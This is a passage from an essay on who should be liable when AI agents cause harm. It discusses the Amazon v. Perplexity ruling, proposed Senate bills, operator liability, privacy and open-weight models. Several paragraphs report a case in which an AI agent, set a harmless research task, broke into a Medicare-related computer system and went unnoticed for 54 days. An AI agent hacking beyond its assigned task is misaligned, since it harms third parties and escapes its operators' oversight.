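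The assistant is partly hosted. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They held that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool, and that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They therefore lifted the ban. In September the court rejected a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

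The judges had good reason for caution, because the statute carries criminal penalties and they worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of people who merely used an AI browser. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". The ruling is therefore weak authority for the view that users, and not providers, must pay when an agent injures someone.

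The outcome could also differ for an agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) advises that a provider might be the one "accessing" a website if its servers contacted the site directly or it had more control over the agent. Keeping the system would then count against the provider.

This gives companies a reason to route an agent's actions through the customer's laptop, even if most of the decision-making still happens on their own servers. Ropes & Gray suggests that such designs carry less risk under the hacking statute. Amazon similarly stayed out of the chain of title in the marketplace cases. A stranger harmed by the agent has no reason to care whose machine sent the final request, so a rule on compensation should probably not depend on it.

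The ruling doesn't resolve the Medicare case either. If whoever directs an agent is the one who accesses the computer, then OpenAI or someone working for it accessed the computer in that case. But the American statute also requires intent. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) reports a general view that OpenAI probably did not violate the statute in the Hugging Face incident, partly because no human decided to break in.

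### The senators' proposals

Josh Hawley, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, held a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to Liu. Graham (2026) reported the next day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

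The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is less strict than Hawley's slogan suggests. As described in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The developer's standard resembles negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), written before the bill appeared, describes the plan as covering "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than negligence.

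"Operator" in this bill seems to mean whoever deploys the agent, which is often the customer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have been both operator and developer. The developer test would be easier to meet, because OpenAI had removed or omitted the usual safeguards and presumably knew what its agents could do. It is much less clear that OpenAI knew what this agent would do, since it took nearly eight weeks to notice.

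Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further at the hearing and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He also thought existing state tort law was flexible enough to cover some of these cases. A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

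A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would require AI agents to act in the user's best interest, according to a summary from his office (2026). *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* adds that a contract could not waive the provider's duties. The bill would protect users against their provider's terms of service but would do less for strangers, whose interests may conflict with the user's.

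### Users choose the task

The most common objection to operator liability is that the user decides what a hosted system does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a version of this argument when it welcomed the ruling in the Amazon case on the ground that "users operate the tool, not Perplexity".

The objection is strong when the task itself is harmful. A man who tells an agent to break into a rival's accounts should pay for the damage. The objection is much weaker when the agent does a harmless task in a harmful way. The Medicare agent's task was to research medical spending, which an ordinary customer might well have requested. That customer would have had no reason to expect a break-in and no way to stop it.

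An operator can be liable even when someone else chooses the journey. Under German law, the keeper of a car must pay for injuries caused by a friend who borrows it, and the friend may be liable too. But the keeper normally knows the friend, whereas an AI provider opens its system to anyone with an account. A fair rule might make the provider liable for how its agent carries out a task and the user liable for a task that is harmful in itself. Some cases would still be difficult, such as the request "Get my deposit back from my landlord, whatever it takes". It is lawful but encourages an agent to go too far, and a court might reasonably hold both the user and the provider liable.

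### Providers can't see every use

A provider also cannot follow what millions of users are doing. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took 54 days to find a break-in by one of its own agents, even though it had started the run itself.

That is a good reason not to assume that a provider was careless whenever it missed something, but a weaker reason to reject strict liability, which doesn't depend on what the defendant saw. The keeper of a dangerous animal is liable even if it escapes while the keeper is asleep. The provider needs to be able to estimate the overall cost of accidents so that it can set its prices and buy insurance. It may not yet be able to do this for agents, because there have been few incidents and the systems change quickly. A cap on compensation, like the one in the Parliament's draft, would make the risk easier to insure, but people with the worst injuries would then bear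 part of the cost.

### Monitoring costs privacy

If providers have to pay for what their agents do, they have a reason to watch their users more closely. OpenAI could search its own test runs without intruding on anyone, but searching customers' conversations in the same way would involve examining medical questions, legal problems and business secrets.

Negligence law also pushes providers to monitor users, perhaps more strongly than strict liability does, because a provider may need to show a court that it monitored enough. Under strict liability, a provider can decide that some monitoring isn't worth the cost and pay for the occasional accident instead. But it would still tend to monitor too much, because the loss of privacy falls on its users.

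Operator liability conflicts with privacy less for agents than for chatbots. A provider can check what an agent does to the outside world, such as logging in to a website or deleting files, without reading everything its user has typed. These checks wouldn't catch all dangerous behaviour, and a list of someone's purchases and logins can be very revealing, but they would concentrate monitoring where strangers are most at risk. A provider can hardly detect harm to the user from bad advice without reading the conversation, so operator liability for chatbots would intrude more on privacy.

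### When the weights leave the provider

Open-weight models contrast most clearly with hosted AI, because control passes to other people without a sale. The developer may keep the copyright, but anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. 葉 notes that such models are harder to oversee because people run them on their own hardware.

Liability based on ownership might leave the developer liable for every copy of a model, whereas liability based on operation falls on whoever runs the copy. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and also offers it as a hosted service, and an agent built on the model wipes a stranger's files. If the agent was running on the developer's servers, the developer is the operator, or one of them. If a small accounting firm was running a downloaded copy, the firm is the only operator. If a cloud company was running the model for the firm and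 managing its updates, the cloud company is the natural backend operator, although it neither designed the model nor owns the copyright.

This is fair to the developer, which can't prevent harm from a system it has no access to, but it may not help the stranger, because the accounting firm may have no insurance and little money. Operator liability might also encourage companies to publish their weights to avoid responsibility. They would lose subscription income, so they would probably be less tempted to publish their most valuable models.

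A developer that loses control of a model on release still chose its training and safeguards, and could have tested how easily other people could remove those safeguards. Releasing the model is much like a manufacturer's decision to ship a product, so ordinary product liability and negligence fit better than operator liability. The Hawley–Murphy bill could also apply, but a court would have to decide whether safeguards count as reasonable precautions if anyone who downloads the model can remove them.
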